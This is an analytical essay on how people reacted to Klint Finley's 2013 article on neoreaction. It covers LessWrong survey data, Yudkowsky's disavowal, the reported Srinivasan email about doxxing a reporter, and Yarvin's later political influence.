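Neoreactionaries were among the first to respond. The blogger Malcolm Pollack, in *Ready For Prime Time?*, wrote that he sympathised with the movement, which had only recently begun to attract "glimmers of mainstream attention". He noted that the comments under Finley's article had brought quite a few neoreactionary bloggers "out of the woodwork". He also passed on a complaint from one of them, Scharlach, that Finley took too narrow a view of a community that included more than monarchists.

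Scharlach had reason to care about this because in April 2013 he had drawn a map of the wider Dark Enlightenment, sorted by theme, which other neoreactionary bloggers shared with approval. His complaint is a fair criticism of the headline but applies less to the article, where Finley mentioned theocrats and spent several paragraphs on race and IQ. A broad view also has a problem, since RationalWiki's *Neoreactionary movement* doubts that even half the people on Scharlach's map would have agreed that they belonged there.

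On 25 November, three days after publication, a reader called Third Position submitted the opening of Finley's article to Slashdot, a technology news forum, where it drew 730 comments. Many were jokes. One serious commenter said that monarchy works until the country gets a Kim Jong Il, and another said that people who propose such systems always assume they or their friends will be in charge. Someone brought up Machiavelli, who thought that rule by one, by a few and by many all decay, and that a republic that combines all three lasts longer.

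One commenter claimed that neoreactionaries wanted to choose the king by genetic fitness, so that the smartest, fittest and most handsome man would rule. Finley had written only that they would replace or supplement the divine right of kings with a "genetic right" of elites. The commenter's exaggeration set off a long exchange about Hitler.

The story reached conservative readers in January 2014. Matt K. Lewis wrote a column in The Week about a new fondness for monarchy on the American right, and Rod Dreher discussed it the same day in The American Conservative, quoting Finley at length. Lewis grouped the neoreactionaries with a scholar who wanted a symbolic "First Citizen" above the president and with Pat Buchanan's praise of Vladimir Putin, though he admitted that these had little to do with each other. He also said the movement seemed to have begun with Peter Thiel's 2009 remark about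 freedom and democracy. Finley had traced it to Yarvin's blog, two years before Thiel's remark, and doubted that Thiel was a neoreactionary.

Lewis quoted the Catholic writer John Zmirak, who objected that a conservative preserves the best of his own tradition, and that the American tradition has no king. This is a good argument against a conservative who wants a monarch, but it would have little force against Yarvin, who wanted to replace American institutions.

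Other writers disagreed about how seriously to take neoreaction. Matthew Walther, in The American Spectator, found neoreactionaries silly and harmless. Corey Pein took them more seriously in *Mouthbreathing Machiavellis*, published in The Baffler in May 2014. Pein traced Yarvin's interest in strongmen to 1991, when, as a student, Yarvin wondered on a discussion board whether the Soviet system brought stronger men to the top than the American one. Pein saw neoreaction as an outgrowth of Silicon Valley's libertarianism and cited Thiel, Srinivasan and Patri Friedman, all of whom Finley had discussed.

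### How many neoreactionaries were there on LessWrong?

The angriest reply came from Eliezer Yudkowsky. In November 2012, a LessWrong user had asked why Moldbug was so popular there. Some time after Finley's article came out, Yudkowsky added a note to the question saying that Moldbug wasn't popular there. He explained that the page had become one of the first Google results for Moldbug's name, and that "sloppy / agenda-promoting journalists such as Klint Finley" were pretending that Moldbug had a following on LessWrong and Hacker News. He couldn't remember anyone else discussing Moldbug on LessWrong in the past year or so, and he recommended Scott Alexander's rebuttal of neoreaction.

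Yudkowsky was unfair to Finley, who had said only that readers might have seen neoreactionaries on those sites. He was more justified in objecting to the idea that Moldbug spoke for resentful people in Silicon Valley, since Finley did suggest something like that with little evidence. Yudkowsky's disavowal was clear, and he repeated it in later years.

LessWrong's own surveys are the best check on how many members held such views.

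| Survey | People who answered | Label | People who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1,195 | Reactionary | 30 (2.5%) |
| 2012 | 1,195 | Moldbuggian | 19 (1.6%) |
| 2013 | 1,636 | Reactionary | 40 (2.4%) |
| 2014 | 1,503 | Neoreactionary | 29 (1.9%) |

Yudkowsky gave 2.5% as the share who called themselves either reactionary or Moldbuggian. *2012 Survey Results* lists the two labels under separate questions, so the combined share, though small, could be anywhere from 2.5%, if every Moldbuggian also ticked "reactionary", to 4.1%, if none did. Alexander opened the 2013 survey on 22 November, the day TechCrunch published Finley's article, according to the list of posts on GreaterWrong (2013), an alternative site for reading LessWrong. Almost all the answers must therefore have come in after the article. The share of reactionaries had hardly changed, so the survey shows no sign that the publicity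 won the movement recruits.

A small share of members can still write many of the comments. Nearly half of the 2012 respondents read LessWrong but never wrote there. If all 30 reactionaries were among the 600 or so who did write, they made up about 5% of the writers. According to a comment in the LessWrong discussion *NRx vs Prog Assumptions*, the site had once had several active neoreactionary posters, who later decided they would rather be elsewhere. When some of them started the blog More Right, a member wrote in the thread *More Right launched* that he hoped it would draw talk of "race realism, pickup, etc." away from LessWrong. Another user wanted to actively discourage neoreactionaries because, though few, they were loud enough to drive other people away.

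So Yudkowsky's memory of hearing almost nothing about Moldbug must be incomplete, even if people were discussing neoreaction without using the name. The critic at Eruditorum Press relied on former members who remembered "a significant chunk" of the community as vocally neoreactionary. Neoreactionaries were a tiny share of the people counted in the surveys, so the former members may have been remembering the volume of argument rather than the number of people.

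Political labels may also hide some agreement with neoreaction. The later surveys asked respondents to rate "human biodiversity", which Finley had described as a new name for scientific racism, from 1 to 5. The average was 2.7 in 2013 and 2.93 in *2014 Survey Results*, just under the midpoint, and in both years at least a quarter of respondents gave it a 4 or 5. Some may have understood the phrase differently, but people who rated it highly tended to rate feminism low, which suggests that many knew its politics. A good number of LessWrong's members were evidently open to one of neoreaction's main claims, although very few supported monarchy. In the same 2012 survey, 36% chose "liberal" as their politics, 30% "libertarian" and 27.5% "socialist".

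*Neoreactionary movement* goes further and compares neoreaction's goal with MIRI's, which it describes as a single benevolent AI governing everyone forever. Both do involve a ruler whom nobody can vote out. But the MIRI proposal it cites, Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", was for an AI that would act on what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Yarvin's chief executive would answer to shareholders. A reader may well find both ideas alarming, but someone who accepts Yudkowsky's has no particular reason to accept Yarvin's.

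### The email about a reporter

On 13 February 2021 The New York Times published "Silicon Valley's Safe Space", Cade Metz's article about Slate Star Codex. It revealed that Balaji Srinivasan and Yarvin had exchanged emails after TechCrunch published Finley's article. In the passage that Boing Boing quoted, Srinivasan said they could not let that kind of story gain traction. If things got "hot", he wrote, it might be interesting to set the Dark Enlightenment audience on "a single vulnerable hostile reporter", to dox the reporter (publish their private information) and send hostile reporting to the reporter's advertisers, friends and contacts.

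Srinivasan did not name a reporter in the passage. Finley is an obvious candidate because he had just written the article that annoyed Srinivasan, but "a single" reporter could be anyone who wrote the next one. The suggestion was also conditional. Business Insider's *Venture capitalist Balaji Srinivasan reportedly suggested doxxing a journalist* (2021) made it sound more definite, describing it as a proposal to dox a journalist who wanted to report on Silicon Valley's ties to neoreaction. Neither outlet reported that anyone acted on the idea. According to Boing Boing, the Times implied that Thiel was part of the discussion and disagreed with Srinivasan. Srinivasan did not reply when Business Insider asked him about the email.

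Nilay Patel, the editor of The Verge, compared the idea to Gamergate, an online harassment campaign that began in 2014 and mostly targeted women in the games industry. Boing Boing made the same comparison but added that it wasn't accusing Srinivasan of any part in Gamergate.

The email makes Finley's guess that Srinivasan would find neoreactionary views repulsive look too kind. Srinivasan was on good enough terms with Yarvin to discuss how they might use Yarvin's readers against the press. He may still have disliked those views, since a person can use an audience without sharing its beliefs. But the email is much better evidence of a link between neoreaction and prominent people in technology than the shared investors and old jobs Finley had listed, and it looks more like coordination than anything in the article.

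Metz described Finley's article as exploring the links between the neoreactionaries, the rationalists and Silicon Valley. The rationalists are hard to find in the TechCrunch article, where Finley never used the word "rationalist" and mentioned LessWrong and MIRI only in passing. Metz was writing about a rationalist blog, which may be why the connection seemed more prominent to him. Yudkowsky had also read more about LessWrong into the article than Finley wrote. According to Boing Boing, Metz had a serious story about technology leaders and the far right but spoiled it by putting Slate Star Codex at the centre.

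### Did neoreaction stay small?

Finley predicted that "pure neoreaction" would "probably never catch on beyond a tiny cult following". Alexander agreed in a retrospective on Astral Codex Ten about ten years later. He called the movement stillborn and put its size at a few hundred very online people.

He thought neoreactionaries had backed the wrong kind of conservatism. They believed that ordinary voters were easily led and needed a competent elite to govern them. This seemed a plausible direction for the right in 2013, just after Mitt Romney's campaign for president. Then Donald Trump won in 2016 by siding with ordinary voters against elites. Young people who wanted a more daring conservatism joined the alt-right, a loose movement of white nationalists and online provocateurs who communicated in jokes and short posts, unlike the neoreactionaries, who wrote 10,000-word essays with statistics.

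*Neoreactionary movement* treats the alt-right as the less intellectual end of neoreaction, and says that neoreaction supplied ideas to parts of it. This suggests more influence than Alexander allowed. His account seems more convincing, because the alt-right took its name from Richard Spencer's white nationalist magazine and disliked long essays, and parts of it were hostile to Yarvin because he is Jewish. But some neoreactionaries did change labels, so the two groups were never fully separate.

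Members of the movement were also quarrelling with each other. One faction, the Hestia Society, expelled Anissimov and claimed ownership of the word "neoreaction". In May 2015 More Right published a ten-part series on neoreactionary accomplishments. All ten parts were about blogging, and the last four were about blogging on hypothetical forms of government. The series was gone within about five weeks.

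A dispute over Yarvin in 2016 partly tested Finley's warning that shaming neoreactionaries would feed their sense of persecution. LambdaConf, a programming conference, accepted a talk from Yarvin after reviewers had judged the proposals without seeing the speakers' names. Several speakers withdrew, organisers cancelled two events attached to the conference, and most of the sponsors left. Yarvin's defenders then raised about $20,000 for LambdaConf, and the dispute became a cause for the alt-right. This was much the reaction Finley had described, but many of the defenders were arguing for free expression, not monarchy, and 348 programmers signed a statement against the conference's decision. The episode made Yarvin better known but did not obviously increase the number of neoreactionaries.

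Others expected more from the movement than Finley did. Boing Boing's *Forget the Tea Party* (2015) quoted the writer Park MacDougald, who thought neoreaction, despite its weirdness, might be "an early warning system" for a future anti-democratic right. He described it as a loose constellation of far-right thought, which was close to Scharlach's view. Both forecasts can be right, since a small group may notice a political change early without causing it.

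Yarvin's later career is the best argument that Finley and Alexander underestimated his potential influence. In 2012, Yarvin proposed to "retire all government employees". In 2021, JD Vance, then a candidate for the Senate, mentioned Yarvin on a podcast while arguing that Trump, if he returned to office, should fire mid-level civil servants and replace them with his own people. Vance became vice president in January 2025, the same month The New York Times published a long interview with Yarvin, and the new administration soon pushed out large numbers of federal employees.

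It is hard to say how much of this was due to Yarvin. In October 2020, before Vance's remark, Trump had signed an order making many civil servants easier to fire, and conservatives have complained about the federal bureaucracy for decades. A politician can also take one suggestion from a writer and leave the rest. Vance's remark shows that he knew Yarvin's work and found part of it useful, but not that he wanted to abolish elections.

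Alexander argued in a later essay on Astral Codex Ten that the ideas that reached politics were close to the opposite of what Moldbug had taught. The early Moldbug told his followers to practise "passivism", which meant refusing every attempt to gain or influence power, including elections, protests, lawsuits and even journalism. He reasoned that a ruler who has to fight for power will govern badly because he will owe favours to his supporters and fear his rivals. He warned most about right-wing populism, and gave Hitler as the example. By Alexander's account, Yarvin now urges Trump, an elected populist, to behave more like a dictator, although Trump has none of the safeguards that Moldbug had called essential.

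This is a strong case that Yarvin contradicted himself but a weaker one that neoreaction failed, because it depends on defining neoreaction by its early blueprints. Finley had defined it more loosely, by its opposition to democracy, and that opposition survived. Alexander wrote that Yarvin had "in some sense" the same ideas as always. Yarvin now praises democracy as a way for voters to install something like a monarch, after which democracy can go away. Alexander's retrospective also dates from before Vance took office, when it was easier to treat the subject as closed.

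Alexander thought other movements had taken over whatever was attractive in neoreaction. Charter cities, for instance, let a company develop a piece of a country's land, while the national government remains responsible for human rights and residents can choose whether to live there. Effective accelerationists, who want AI and other technology to advance as fast as possible, kept some of Nick Land's enthusiasm but dropped his views on race. Neither idea requires a king, and someone could come to support either idea without having heard of Moldbug.

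Finley's forecast about "pure" neoreaction has held up. There is still no sizeable movement for monarchy or for a country owned by shareholders, though the word "pure" made the prediction fairly safe. Finley's vaguer claim, that "a certain set of ideas" was spreading among start-ups, came closer to describing Yarvin's later influence. Yarvin gained readers with money and political office, most of whom had no need to call themselves neoreactionaries.
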